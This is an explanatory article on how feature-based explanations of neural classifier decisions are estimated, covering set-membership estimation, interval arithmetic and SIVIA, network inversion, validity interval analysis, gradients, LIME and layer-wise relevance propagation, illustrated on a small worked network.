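# Explaining neural classifier decisions by estimating which input features drive the output

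## What is estimated when a classifier's decision is explained

A neural classifier is a function that takes a list of feature values, such as the measurements of a flower or the brightness of each pixel in an image, and returns a score for each class. Training adjusts the function's internal numbers, called weights, until the scores agree with a collection of labelled examples. The trained function often classifies new cases well, but a person can learn little from its formula about why it classified a particular case as it did. For example, Adam and Likas (2023), in *A Set Membership Approach to Discovering Feature Relevance and Explaining Neural Classifier*, trained a modest network to recognise handwritten digits. It has 784 input pixels, 100 neurons in the middle and ten output scores, for a total of 79,510 adjustable numbers.

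A post-hoc explanation accounts for a trained model's decision without changing the model. Montavon, Samek and Müller (2018), in *Methods for interpreting and understanding deep neural networks*, define an explanation as the collection of features that contributed to the decision on a given example, with a relevance score for each if available. Every method replaces the network's whole function with a smaller quantity, such as a slope or a range of values that leave the decision unchanged, and computes or estimates that quantity instead of reading scores directly off the network. The methods differ considerably in which quantity they choose.

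### From features to a score

A network passes its input through layers of neurons. Each neuron multiplies the values from the previous layer by its weights, adds up the products and a constant, and applies a simple nonlinear function to the sum. A common choice is ReLU (rectified linear unit), which keeps positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero. Without the nonlinear function, any stack of layers would amount to a single weighted sum.

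The last layer produces the logits, one raw score per class. A softmax function turns several logits into probabilities by exponentiating each and dividing by the sum of the exponentials. A yes-or-no classifier needs only one logit z, and the probability of "yes" is 1/(1 + e^(−z)), which equals 0.5 when z is 0 and approaches 1 as z grows.

A network small enough to check by hand makes the methods easier to compare. It has two features, x1 and x2, each between −1 and 1. Two hidden neurons compute ReLU(x1) and ReLU(−x1), and their sum is |x1|, the size of x1 without its sign. The feature x2 goes straight to the output. The whole classifier is

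logit = 4 − 8|x1| + 2·x2

The input (0.25, 0.5) gives a logit of 4 − 2 + 1 = 3 and a probability of 0.953, so the classifier assigns it to the class. The logit ranges from −6 to 6 over all possible inputs.

A feature attribution is an explanation that gives each feature one number, often with a sign. The survey *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) defines it on the logit. The scale matters because the probability flattens out near 0 and 1. A rise in the logit from −1 to 1 takes the probability from 0.27 to 0.73, while an equal rise from 3 to 5 takes it only from 0.95 to 0.99, so on the probability scale a feature can look weak merely because the output is already close to 1. Adam and Likas work with the sigmoid output, but they ask whether it falls inside a band, and any such band corresponds exactly to a band on the logit. For a single sigmoid output, a probability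 of at least 0.8 is the same condition as a logit of at least 1.386.

### Two unknown functions

The phrase "unknown function" has two easily confused meanings in this literature. Adam and Likas use it for the true mapping from inputs to classes, which the classifier approximates. The classifier itself is also unknown in a sense, since people who have all its weights may still not understand its behaviour.

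In *How to Explain Individual Classification Decisions*, Baehrens, Schroeter and colleagues (2009) distinguish the ideal classifier g*, which picks the class least likely to be wrong for every input, from the trained classifier g. Computing g* would require the full probability distribution of inputs and labels, which nobody has, so they set out to explain g.

An explanation can therefore describe g accurately and still be wrong about the world. One of Adam and Likas's networks, which sorts the iris data, a classic set of 150 flowers from three species, misclassifies a single versicolor as virginica. A correct explanation of that decision would teach a botanist little about virginica. Models can also make equivalent predictions but have different feature attributions. *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation* (2026) found this in a study with 93,510 comparisons of tree, linear and neural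 models, and it traces most of the gap to the type of model. Neural networks also differed among themselves, which the paper's theorem does not account for.

Whether it is better to explain the model or the world depends on the use. *True to the Model or True to the Data?* (Chen, Janizek and colleagues, 2020) compares the two choices in credit risk and biology, and finds that a different one does better in each example. A loan applicant needs to know what the lender's model depends on, including its quirks. A biologist who fits a model to laboratory data usually does so only to learn about the biology.

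For a classifier whose weights are known, Montavon and colleagues distinguish a functional understanding, meaning how its outputs depend on its inputs, from a mechanistic understanding of its inner workings. Feature explanations aim at functional understanding. Researchers disagree about how far mechanistic understanding can go. In December 2026, Lindsey reported in *Interpretability team priorities update* that the interpretability team at the AI company Anthropic had shifted its focus from a long-term effort to understand network mechanisms fully to work of more immediate use for safety. Cammarata is far more hopeful in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an essay from the research company Goodfire. He proposes, as a working hypothesis, that researchers can now understand most neurons even in very large models.

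### Point estimates and set estimates

Estimation starts with a quantity that nobody can observe directly, measurements that depend on it, and an assumption about how wrong those measurements may be. In *Set-Membership Localization via Range Measurements*, Calafiore (2026) addresses the problem of locating an object from its distances to several known points, called anchors. The kind of laser sensor he mentions is accurate to within 3 centimetres. If it reads 200 centimetres, the object is between 197 and 203 centimetres from the anchor, so on flat ground it lies in a narrow ring around the anchor. Two more anchors give two more rings, and the object must be where all three overlap.

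Most localization methods produce a point estimate, the one position that best fits the readings. Set membership estimation keeps every position consistent with the readings and the error bound, so its estimate is the whole overlap of the three rings. Since the overlap can have an awkward shape, Calafiore computes a box or an ellipsoid that is certain to contain it, and the centre of that enclosure can serve as a point estimate. The approach assumes nothing about how the errors are distributed within their bounds, but it depends heavily on the bounds themselves. If one reading is off by 5 centimetres, the true position may fall outside the set, or the rings may not meet at all.

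Adam and Likas give the general form, in which a measurement y equals F(x) + e. Here x is the unknown, F is a known function, and the error e is no larger than some ε. The set estimate contains every x for which F(x) lies within ε of y. F need not have an inverse, which is a reason to prefer a set estimate. In the small network, for example, if x2 is known to be 0.5 and the logit is exactly 3, x1 could be either 0.25 or −0.25, and the output doesn't determine which. A set estimator returns both values, while a point estimator has to choose one.

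### The parts of the estimate when the subject is a decision

Adam and Likas apply this scheme to classifiers. F is now the trained network, the measurement is its output, and the unknown is the set of feature values that would have led to the same decision. A trained network always returns the same output for the same input, so the error cannot come from noise. But its output for a correctly classified case rarely reaches exactly 1, and Adam and Likas treat the shortfall as the bounded error. In their main iris experiments, any output from 0.8 to 1 counts as the same decision.

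The analyst chooses this output band, and it only loosely resembles a sensor's tolerance. A manufacturer can test whether a sensor is accurate to 3 centimetres, but no test establishes that 0.8 is the right limit for the band. A wider band admits more feature values and gives a less precise explanation. Interval analysis, which computes with ranges of numbers, can make the resulting set rigorous, but only for the band the analyst chose.

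Attribution methods also fit the scheme, with some adjustment. The unknown is a list of numbers, one per feature, and the measurements are the classifier's outputs at chosen inputs. Error arises when the method uses only some of the inputs it needs, or when it fits a straight line to a curved function. Some attributions have no such error. For example, a network's slope at a given input can be computed exactly from its weights, so it is not an estimate in the statistical sense, though it may not answer the question the person asked.

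*Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) defines an estimand as a quantity that would answer the question of interest if someone could compute it exactly, and an estimator as a procedure that approximates that quantity from data. More samples improve an estimator but cannot correct a badly chosen estimand.

Bordt, Raidl and von Luxburg (2024), in *Rethinking Explainable Machine Learning as Applied Statistics*, take the same point further by describing an explanation as a statistic of a function. Just as an average reduces a data set to one number, an explanation reduces a complicated function to a few numbers, possibly using a particular input and a distribution of data. Such a statistic is useful only if it is clear which intuitive question it answers. They argue that a counterfactual explanation meets this condition, since it shows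 what would have to change for a different prediction, but they think most feature attributions do not. These methods are all meant to find the important features, but their results differ so much that they cannot all be capturing one idea of importance. Sarpong and Commey cite a comparison by Krishna and colleagues in which the median rank correlation between explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5 across six attribution methods and four tasks.

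Importance may have several legitimate meanings, so disagreement on that scale does not prove that anyone made a computational error. If there are several meanings, the remedy is to state which one a method uses. Sarpong and Commey come close to this view, holding that no attribution method is free of assumptions. They ask authors to report theirs, including what the method compares the input with and what it means for a feature to be absent.

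### Relevance, direction and access

A feature's relevance is how much the decision depends on it, under a stated definition of dependence. Its direction is whether raising it from its present value raises or lowers the class score. Baehrens and colleagues get both from the slope for each feature, using the sign for direction and the absolute value for relevance. Other methods give only relevance. A common form of sensitivity analysis, described by Montavon and colleagues, squares each slope and so discards the sign. Adam and Likas's relevance measure runs from 0 to 1, so it has no sign either.

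Both notions can be local, concerning the decision on one input, or global, concerning the classifier across all inputs. Baehrens and colleagues illustrate the difference with a classifier that picks out a right-angled triangle of points in the plane. Over the whole data set, the two coordinates are equally important. But along each of the two shorter edges, the classification depends almost entirely on one coordinate. The two coordinates contribute together only at the corners and along the longest edge. A global summary can also completely hide a feature's influence if the feature raises the score in one region and lowers it in another, and the two effects cancel.

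What a researcher can estimate also depends on their access to the classifier. With the weights, they can compute exact slopes or bound the output over a whole range of inputs. With only queries, they can submit inputs and record scores, or sometimes just class labels. When only labels are available, Baehrens and colleagues fit a second, smoother classifier to the original's labels and compute the slopes of that copy. They can generate as many labels as they like, but they warn that the fitting needs care when there are many features. Without queries, the target of the estimate has to change. *ExplainerPFN* (2026) presents a method for this case that uses the data and a record of predictions. Its attributions are necessarily true to the data, since nobody can check them against the model.

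Queries cannot distinguish two networks that differ internally but compute the same function, whereas inspecting the weights can. In the small network, for example, replacing ReLU(x1) + ReLU(−x1) with 2·ReLU(x1) − x1 saves a neuron and changes no output. This limit is harmless for feature explanations, because an explanation of how the output depends on the features should be the same for both versions. Sarpong and Commey call this requirement implementation invariance and list it among the properties by which researchers judge attribution methods.

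### Explaining and reproducing

Someone with a copy of a classifier's weights can reproduce every output and still not understand why the classifier produced it. European law now distinguishes between reproducing a decision and explaining it. The EU Court of Justice's press release *Automated credit assessment* (2025) describes the leading case. An Austrian mobile operator refused a customer a contract worth €10 a month because an automated assessment by Dun & Bradstreet had found her credit standing insufficient, and she asked how the assessment worked. The Court held that neither a complex mathematical formula nor a detailed description of every step would satisfy her right to an explanation, because neither is concise and intelligible enough. However, it might be sufficient to tell her to what extent different personal data would have led to a different result.

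The case also shows that an explanation must be more than easy to understand. According to the Austrian court that referred the dispute, the information Dun & Bradstreet gave the customer showed her credit standing to be very good, the opposite of the result for which she had been refused the contract. Such an explanation lacks faithfulness, meaning that it does not reflect what the output depended on. Some methods try to achieve faithfulness by fitting a surrogate, a simpler model that imitates the classifier, and measuring its fidelity, or how closely its outputs match the classifier's. Researchers have long disagreed about whether a surrogate with high fidelity also gives a faithful explanation.

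The small network's whole formula fits on one line, so there is nothing to imitate, but it is still not obvious which feature mattered at (0.25, 0.5) or which way each one pushed. The present value of x1 lowers the class's logit by two points compared with x1 = 0, and raises it by six compared with x1 = 1. The present value of x2 raises the logit by one point compared with x2 = 0, and by three compared with x2 = −1. The effect of small changes around the present values is a different quantity again, and so is the distance x1 could move before the decision changed.

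## 1989 to 2019: Finding the inputs that produce a given output

Finding how far x1 can move before the small network changes its decision means working backwards from the network's output. The analyst fixes an output, or a range of outputs, and looks for the inputs that produce it. Control engineers worked on this kind of problem to recover unknown quantities from imprecise measurements, and they developed ways to enclose every solution at once. From about 1989, neural network researchers worked on it to find out what a trained network responds to. Most of them looked for solutions one at a time.

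### Errors with known bounds

In *Optimal Estimation theory for dynamic systems with set membership uncertainty*, Milanese and Vicino (1991) review set membership estimation, which engineers had studied since the late 1960s as an alternative to treating errors as random draws from a probability distribution. They call the error "unknown but bounded". The bound may apply to the error in each measurement or to a total over all measurements, such as the sum of the squared errors.

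Suppose an engineer models a quantity as a straight line in time, θ1 + θ2·t, and measures 5 at t = 1 with an error of at most 0.5. Then θ1 + θ2 must lie between 4.5 and 5.5, which is a strip in the plane of possible pairs (θ1, θ2). A measurement at another time gives a strip at a different angle, and the two overlap in a parallelogram. More measurements trim the parallelogram. Whenever the model is linear in its unknowns, the set of values consistent with every measurement has flat sides, and an algorithm can find its corners exactly.

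Nonlinear models are harder because the solution set can bend or break into separate pieces. Jaulin and Walter (1993), in *Guaranteed Nonlinear Parameter Estimation via Interval Computations*, list the problems with searching for a single best value instead. The usual search improves an initial guess step by step, so it can stop at a value that is only the best in its neighbourhood. If several values fit equally well, the search returns one of them without indicating that others exist. Trying many values at random or on a grid doesn't solve this, since a small patch of solutions can always lie between the points tried.

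For Jaulin and Walter, error bounds may come from a sensor's specification sheet or simply express "how far we are prepared to go in accepting discrepancies". The output band that an analyst picks for a classifier is a bound of the second kind, which appeared in the engineering literature well before anyone used one to explain a classifier's decisions.

### Computing with intervals

Interval arithmetic replaces each number in a calculation with a range. Adding two intervals means adding their lower ends and adding their upper ends, so [1, 2] + [3, 5] = [4, 7]. Subtraction takes the second interval's upper end from the first's lower end, and its lower end from the first's upper end, so [1, 2] − [3, 5] = [−4, −1]. Multiplication uses the smallest and largest of the four products of the ends, so [−1, 2] × [3, 5] = [−5, 10]. Division works the same way, provided the divisor does not contain zero.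 A function that never decreases, such as ReLU or the sigmoid, needs to be applied only to the two ends.

An inclusion function takes a box of inputs (one interval per feature) and returns an interval guaranteed to contain every output from that box. Jaulin and Walter also require the width of the output interval to shrink to zero as the box does. The easiest to build is the "natural" inclusion function, which evaluates the original formula step by step with intervals in place of numbers. A neural network consists of multiplications, additions and simple nonlinear functions, so it has a natural inclusion function, which takes little more computation than running the network forwards.

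The result is safe but can be too wide. In the small network with x2 held at 0.5, the logit is 5 − 8·(ReLU(x1) + ReLU(−x1)). If x1 ranges over [−1, 1], each of the two neurons has the range [0, 1], so the computed range is [0, 2] for their sum and [−11, 5] for the logit. The logit's true range is [−3, 5], because the sum is |x1|, which never exceeds 1. The addition rule does not account for both neurons depending on the same x1, so it includes the case where both equal 1, which would require x1 to be 1 and −1 at once.

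### Set inversion by bisection

Jaulin and Walter's algorithm, SIVIA (Set Inversion Via Interval Analysis), uses an inclusion function to find all the inputs whose outputs fall in a chosen band. It begins with one large box covering every input of interest, and it needs a tolerance, which is the width below which it will stop dividing boxes. It then repeats these steps:

1. Compute the output interval of the current box. If the interval lies wholly inside the band, the box is feasible, and the algorithm keeps it.
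2. If the interval lies wholly outside the band, the box is infeasible, and the algorithm discards it.
3. If neither test succeeds, the box is undecided. The algorithm cuts it in half and puts both halves on a waiting list, unless the box is already narrower than the tolerance, in which case it sets the box aside.
4. Take the next box from the waiting list, and stop when the list is empty.

Every point in the feasible boxes is a solution, so together these boxes form an inner enclosure of the solution set. Adding the boxes that were set aside gives an outer enclosure, which contains every solution. Under mild technical conditions, both enclosures converge to the solution set as the tolerance shrinks.

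On the small network, with x2 = 0.5 and an output band of 0.8 to 1, the logit must be at least 1.386. It has no upper limit, because a probability of 1 corresponds to an infinite logit. The search for negative x1 mirrors the search for positive x1, which begins as follows.

| Box for x1 | Computed logit | Result |
|---|---|---|
| [−1, 1] | [−11, 5] | undecided |
| [0, 1] | [−3, 5] | undecided |
| [0.5, 1] | [−3, 1] | infeasible |
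| [0, 0.5] | [1, 5] | undecided |
| [0, 0.25] | [3, 5] | feasible |
| [0.25, 0.5] | [1, 3] | undecided |
| [0.25, 0.375] | [2, 3] | feasible |
| [0.375, 0.5] | [1, 2] | undecided |

At each width, only one box on each side stays undecided, the one containing the edge of the solution set. With a tolerance of 0.001, which Adam and Likas also use in their main iris experiments, the algorithm stops after eleven halvings and 43 evaluations of the network. The inner enclosure then runs from −0.4512 to 0.4512 and the outer one from −0.4521 to 0.4521. The exact edge, calculated algebraically, is at (5 − 1.386)/8 ≈ 0.4517. A grid with the same spacing would take about 2,000 evaluations and leave the values between its points unverified.

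### Feasible boxes that fail the test

Both of SIVIA's tests are sufficient but not necessary. If the computed interval lies inside the band, the box is certainly feasible, but a feasible box can fail the test because the computed interval is too wide. For example, the true logits for the box [−0.4, 0.4] run from 1.8 to 5, all inside the band, but the computed interval is [−1.4, 5]. Adam and Likas therefore incorrectly describe the feasibility condition as necessary and sufficient, whereas Jaulin and Walter correctly give it only as sufficient. The mistake does not affect SIVIA's guarantee that it never accepts a box containing a wrong value. SIVIA can still accept this box by cutting it at zero, since the computed interval is exact on each half.

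The width of the computed intervals depends on how the network is written. The equivalent version with one neuron fewer, which computes |x1| as 2·ReLU(x1) − x1, has a computed logit of [−19, 13] on the box [−1, 1]. With the same tolerance as before, SIVIA leaves three undecided boxes at the positive edge instead of one. The two versions therefore have different enclosures at a given tolerance, even though their true solution set is the same, and the second version needs more computation.

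Better weights cannot remove the problem entirely. *The Fundamental Limits of Interval Arithmetic for Neural Networks* (Mirman, Baader and Vechev, 2021) considers three points on a line, with −2 and 2 in one class and 0 in the other. The task is to find a ReLU network that gives each point's class to every input up to halfway to its neighbour, and to prove with interval arithmetic that it does. The output of such a network must cross zero at exactly −1 and 1. Mirman and colleagues prove that if a ReLU network has the same output at two inputs, some box strictly between them has a computed interval containing that output. Some interval strictly inside (−1, 1) therefore has a computed range that includes zero, although every true output in it is positive, so the proof fails for any such network. Networks that classify the three points as required do exist, even with a single hidden layer.

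In the small network, the logit is 1.386 at x1 = −0.4517 and x1 = 0.4517. The computed range for the box [−0.226, 0.226] also falls to 1.386, although the lowest true logit in that box is 3.19. A single interval evaluation can therefore prove only half of the true symmetric range.

Mirman and colleagues also have a stronger result for networks with one hidden layer. They place points two units apart on a line, with alternating labels, and ask for a proof that each label holds within a distance α of its point. No such network can be proved correct in this way if there are at least 2/α + 5 points, with 2/α rounded up. For α = 0.5, that is nine points.

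These theorems apply when each region is evaluated once, without being cut into smaller boxes. SIVIA can cut regions, so the imprecision mostly means that it needs more boxes. The theorems also depend on the type of neuron. If the small network had one neuron that computed |x1| directly, the interval for [−1, 1] would be exact, [−3, 5]. Mirman and colleagues note that their theorems do not carry over to such neurons, but in preliminary experiments they did not find networks with these neurons any easier to train or verify.

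### Inverting a network one input at a time

Neural network researchers adapted the training method to find inputs that produce a given output. Training normally compares the network's output with a target, passes the error back through the layers and adjusts the weights to reduce it. Linden and Kindermann (1989), in *Inversion of multilayer nets*, keep the weights fixed and adjust the input instead, until the output is as close as possible to the target. They proposed using the method to test how reliable a network is and to see which features it detects. Lu, Kita and Nishikawa (1999), in *Inverting Feedforward Neural Networks Using Linear and Nonlinear Programming*, credit the first iterative inversion method to Williams and say that Linden and Kindermann rediscovered it independently.

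Suppose the target logit is 3 and x2 stays at 0.5. Gradient descent on half the squared error, with a step size of 0.01, starts at x1 = 0.9, moves to 0.484, then to 0.334, and settles at 0.25. If it starts at −0.9, it settles at −0.25. Both values produce the target logit, but neither run shows that the other solution exists. Linden and Kindermann state that the inversion is not unique and depends on the starting point. Lu and colleagues call the results "random inversions" for the same reason.

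Other researchers tried to make the choice less arbitrary. Rossen (1990), in *Closed-Form Inversion of Backpropagation Networks*, computes an input from the output without a search. When many inputs produce the same output, his formula picks the one with no component along the directions that leave the output unchanged. The survey by Jensen, Reed and colleagues (1999), *Inversion of feedforward neural networks*, covers evolutionary methods, which keep a population of candidate inputs and can find many solutions in one run. But finding many solutions does not establish that all the points between them are also solutions.

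Lu and colleagues come closer to describing the solution set. They treat inversion as an optimisation problem in which the network's equations and the permitted input ranges are constraints, and the user chooses what to optimise. Minimising and then maximising one feature gives the smallest and largest values it can take for a given output. The user can also minimise the distance from a reference input, which finds the smallest change to that input that would make the network produce a different output. The method accepts a range of outputs as well as a single one.

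Optimisation has two weaknesses if one wants a guarantee. The problem is generally nonconvex, so a solver can stop early and miss the true extreme. Even the true extremes don't establish which values between them qualify. If the band for the small network were a logit from 1.386 to 3, the smallest and largest x1 would still be −0.4517 and 0.4517, but no value strictly between −0.25 and 0.25 would qualify. SIVIA would return the two separate pieces.

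### Validity intervals

Sebastian Thrun connected inversion with intervals. He had worked on inversion with Linden in *Inversion in Time* (1990). A few years later, his *Extracting Rules from Artificial Neural Networks with Distributed Representations* introduced validity interval analysis, which assigns an interval to every input, neuron and output. The algorithm then shrinks these intervals by removing values that cannot occur together.

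Thrun's method has a forward phase, which uses the intervals in one layer to tighten those in the next, and a backward phase, which uses the intervals in a later layer to tighten those in earlier layers. Between two layers, the only nonlinear part is the function inside each neuron. Thrun removes this function by translating each neuron's output interval into an interval for its weighted sum, which leaves a set of linear inequalities. Linear programming, a standard method for finding the largest or smallest value of a weighted sum under such inequalities, then gives the new bounds.

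To prove that every input in a box belongs to a class, Thrun assumes the opposite and looks for a contradiction. His networks used sigmoid neurons, but the same steps work on the small network, where SIVIA could not decide the box [−0.4, 0.4] without cutting it. If the logit were at most 1.386 somewhere in that box, the two hidden neurons would have to add up to at least 0.4517 there. Neither can exceed 0.4, so each would have to be at least 0.0517. But the first neuron is above zero only when x1 is positive, and the second only when x1 is negative. Both can't be above zero at once, so the whole box keeps the decision. The backward phase takes into account the connection between the two neurons, which the forward calculation ignored.

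Thrun tested the method on a network that models a robot arm with five joints. He wanted rules that separate safe combinations of joint angles from those that would drive the tip of the arm into the table. He started from a random combination, enlarged the box around it as long as the algorithm could still prove the class, and then repeated this from a combination that no rule yet covered. In one case, the proof still held without eight of the ten original limits. The remaining rule was that the arm is safe if the second joint is at 90.5 degrees or less and the third is at 27.3 degrees or less, which covers 17.1% of all combinations. This rule is an explanation in a strong sense, because it guarantees the class whatever the angles of the other three joints.

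Few rules were this broad. According to Thrun's table of results, the first ten rules covered 30.2% of the space, the first hundred 47.8%, the first thousand 61.6% and the first ten thousand 84.4%. (Thrun writes in the text that 11 rules cover more than half of the space, which does not fit the table.) Rules near the boundary between safe and unsafe had to be small, as SIVIA's boxes must be near the edge of a solution set.

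Thrun also noted that his algorithm treats each pair of layers separately, which makes the intervals wider than necessary, so it can fail to prove a correct rule. He doubted that every network can be described compactly in rules. Hernández-Espinosa, Fernández-Redondo and Ortiz-Gómez nevertheless continued in this direction in *A New Rule Extraction Algorithm based on Interval Arithmetic*. They inverted networks with interval arithmetic and obtained box-shaped rules, one of which covered 86% of a network's output.

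### SIVIA on trained networks

Adam, Karras and colleagues (2015) later applied the full engineering method to neural classifiers in *Reliable estimation of a neural network's domain of validity through interval analysis*, using SIVIA to invert a trained network. Parameter estimation usually starts from known inputs and finds unknown parameters. Here the weights are fixed after training, and the input features are the unknowns. SIVIA encloses the network's domain of validity, which is the region of inputs for which the score of a class is above a chosen threshold.

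For the small network with both features free and a threshold of 0.8, this region makes up about a third of all possible inputs. Adam and Likas report that a follow-up in 2019 used such regions to derive measures of how well a classifier generalises to new cases. The calculation is deterministic, so unlike cross-validation it doesn't depend on how the data is split into training and test sets. However, a region's volume counts every combination of feature values equally, including those that no real flower or loan applicant has, so it does not replace an error rate. Godard (2024) continues this work with a method that bounds the largest error any nonlinear estimator, including a neural network, can make.

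The number of features limits the whole approach. When only x1 varies, the edge of the solution set is two points, and each ends up in one undecided box. When x2 also varies, the edge becomes two slanted lines across the square of possible inputs, and covering both with boxes less than 0.001 wide takes more than 4,000 of them. With three features, the edge is a surface, and the count rises into the millions. In general, if k boxes fit along the range of each feature, an edge that crosses the whole space of n features needs at least about k^(n−1) boxes. For ten features and a very coarse k of 10, that is a billion boxes.

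Jaulin and Walter reported from the start that computing time grows exponentially with the number of unknowns, and they put the realistic limit at fewer than ten. The waiting list, however, takes little memory. Adam and Likas call the computation intolerable at about ten features. Nasiotis (2023), in *Accelerating SIVIA (Set Inversion via Interval Analysis)*, ran the algorithm on graphics processors, with results from a slowdown to an 8,000-fold speed-up over the sequential version. At a resolution of a thousandth of each range, one more feature multiplies the number of boxes by about a thousand, so even the largest speed-up offsets little more than one extra feature.

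Most verification methods that can handle larger networks start from a given set of inputs and bound the outputs, so they do not directly find the inputs that produce a given output. *Provably Bounding Neural Network Preimages* (2023) considers this reverse task, such as finding every state from which a controlled vehicle would hit an obstacle one step later. It describes the task as even harder because networks are generally not invertible.

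Adam and Likas later avoided this computation by varying one feature at a time and holding the others at their current values, so each search has one dimension. This gives a narrower range for each feature. With x2 held at 0.5, the small network keeps its decision for x1 up to 0.4517, but if x2 can rise to 1, x1 can go as high as 0.5767.

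## 2010 to 2017: Gradients, local linear models and Shapley values

The range of x1 that keeps the small network's decision has no sign, so it does not show whether the current value of 0.25 supports the class or counts against it. Most explanation methods introduced between 2010 and 2017 instead give each feature one signed number. They can handle images with thousands of pixels, which SIVIA cannot, but their results often differ. For x1 at the input (0.25, 0.5), the gradient is −8, a linear fit over the whole range has slope 0, SHAP gives +2 and integrated gradients give −2. All four numbers are correct, but they measure different things, so their signs have different meanings.

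### The slope at one point

A gradient is a list of slopes, one per feature, each giving the rate at which the class score changes when that feature rises slightly and the others stay fixed. Baehrens and colleagues explain a yes-or-no decision by the gradient of the class probability. The small network's logit has a slope of −8 for x1 and 2 for x2. Multiplying these by p(1 − p), which is 0.045 here, gives the slopes of the probability, −0.36 and 0.09. One backward pass computes every slope, so extra features add little computation.

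The sign of a slope gives the direction of the feature's effect, but conventions differ. For problems with several classes, Baehrens and colleagues take the slope of the probability that the input does not belong to its assigned class, so a positive slope means that increasing the feature makes the assigned class less likely.

They applied the method to a classifier that predicts whether a chemical compound causes mutations. The classifier was a Gaussian process, a statistical model that gives smooth class probabilities, and its features were counts of 142 molecular substructures. They computed gradients for 4,512 test compounds and ranked the substructures by average slope. Nine of ten substructures that chemists already knew to cause mutations came near the top, with a mean rank of 19. Five that counteract mutations had a mean rank of 138. Epoxides, one of the harmful substructures, generally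 had positive slopes, but in steroids their slopes were just below zero. Toxicologists had known since 1983 that epoxides in steroids do not cause mutations. These results support the classifier and the explanations jointly, since a fault in either could have produced results that contradicted the chemistry.

A slope can miss a feature's importance because it describes only the effect of small changes. Baehrens and colleagues describe a cluster of points with a cluster of the other class on each side. The class probability peaks at the centre of the middle cluster, so the slope there is zero, even though horizontal position alone determines the class. They suggest using second derivatives at such points, which identify the relevant feature but give no direction, because moving either way lowers the probability. If the probability is completely flat around the input, second derivatives do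 not help either.

*Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) gives a one-feature example, the function 1 − ReLU(1 − x), which rises from 0 at x = 0 to 1 at x = 1 and then stays at 1. At x = 2 the slope is zero, although x is responsible for the whole rise. The small network has a different problem at x1 = 0, where the logit has a sharp peak and its slope is undefined. Common software treats the slope of ReLU at zero as zero, so it computes a slope of 0 for x1, but 8 for the equivalent version of the network that computes |x1| as 2·ReLU(x1) − x1.

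### The slope over a neighbourhood

Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, proposed LIME (local interpretable model-agnostic explanations), which fits a simple surrogate to the classifier near one input. LIME needs only queries. It creates variations of the input, records the classifier's score for each, and gives more weight to variations closer to the original. With a linear surrogate g, it minimises

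Σ π(z)·(f(z) − g(z))² + Ω(g), where π(z) = exp(−D(x, z)²/σ²)

Here f is the classifier, x the input, z a variation of x, and D the distance between x and z. The term Ω limits how many features the surrogate may use, and the width σ sets the size of the neighbourhood. The surrogate's coefficients form the explanation.

The width can change the result greatly. The table gives the slope for x1 when the variations cover the small network's input range evenly.

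| Width σ | Slope for x1 |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | −8.0 |
| 0.25 | −6.7 |
| 0.5 | −3.8 |
| 1 | −1.1 |
| Equal weights everywhere | 0 |

A narrow neighbourhood lies almost entirely on one side of the peak at x1 = 0, so the fit reproduces the gradient. A wide one covers both sides, where the logit's slopes have opposite signs and partly cancel. With equal weights they cancel completely. These numbers have no sampling error, because each is the best linear fit for its width.

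The slope of 0 comes from a fit that accounts for none of the variation that x1 causes, which is a sign that the slope may be misleading. Ribeiro and colleagues recommend measuring how well the surrogate fits the variations and showing the result to the user. They acknowledge that there may be no faithful linear explanation if the classifier is strongly nonlinear even near the input.

For text and images, LIME removes whole words or replaces patches of similar pixels with grey, rather than changing feature values gradually. The surrogate's inputs record only which parts are present, so a positive coefficient means that the presence of a word or patch raises the score. If the small network's features were switched on and off in this way, with "off" meaning a value of 0, the coefficient of x1 would be −2 at any width. That coefficient would compare the logit at x1 = 0.25 with the logit at x1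 = 0, whereas the slopes in the table describe how the logit changes as x1 varies.

Ribeiro and colleagues used LIME on a text classifier that separated messages about Christianity from messages about atheism. The classifier was 94% accurate on new messages from the same collection, but LIME showed that it relied on words such as "Posting" and "Host". "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training messages, and 99% of those were in the atheism class. A developer could tell from the explanation, but not from the accuracy figure, that the classifier would probably fail on messages from other sources. In 2016, an explanation with 5,000 variations took under three seconds on a laptop for a random forest of 1,000 decision trees, and about ten minutes for Google's Inception image network.

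### Dividing up the output

Slopes do not add up to the score. At (0.25, 0.5) they sum to −6, while the logit is 3. Other methods satisfy completeness, which means the attributions sum to the output minus a reference value, either the output at some neutral point or an average output. Each attribution is a feature's share of that difference. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, call a version of this rule local accuracy, and game theorists call it efficiency.

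*On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation* (Bach, Binder and colleagues, 2015) introduced layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which divides the output score itself among the input features. LRP treats the score as relevance and passes it back through the network. Each neuron distributes its relevance among its inputs in proportion to what they contributed to its weighted sum. This requires the weights and the value of every neuron but not gradients, so LRP also works for neurons with non-differentiable activation functions. Positive relevance is evidence for the class, and negative relevance is evidence against it.

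In the small network, the output neuron adds a constant of 4, a contribution of −2 from x1 and a contribution of 1 from x2. The basic rule uses these contributions as the relevances of x1 and x2, and assigns the remaining 4 to the constant. Bach and colleagues let the analyst divide the constant's share among the inputs. An equal split would give x1 a relevance of 0 and x2 a relevance of 3.

They also show that completeness alone does not make an explanation sensible. Dividing the output in proportion to the absolute size of each contribution gives shares that add up correctly, but every share has the same sign as the output, even for features that count against the class.

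Another weakness of the basic rule is that it divides by the sum of the contributions, so relevance can become extremely large when positive and negative contributions nearly cancel. The alpha-beta rule instead shares relevance among the positive and negative contributions separately. In the notation of *Interpreting the Predictions of Complex ML Models by Layer-wise Relevance Propagation* (2016), the positive contributions share α times the neuron's relevance and the negative ones share −β times, and α − β must equal 1. If α is 2 and β is 1 at the output neuron, the relevance of x1 is −3. In the equivalent network that computes |x1| as 2·ReLU(x1) − x1, x1 makes a positive contribution of 2 and a negative one of −4, and its relevance is −1.29.

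Sundararajan and colleagues object to LRP because it lacks implementation invariance. Some versions of LRP also don't show whether a feature counts for or against the output. *Explaining NonLinear Classification Decisions with Deep Taylor Decomposition* (2015) derives propagation rules from a linear approximation in each layer, and under the paper's conditions every relevance is zero or positive.

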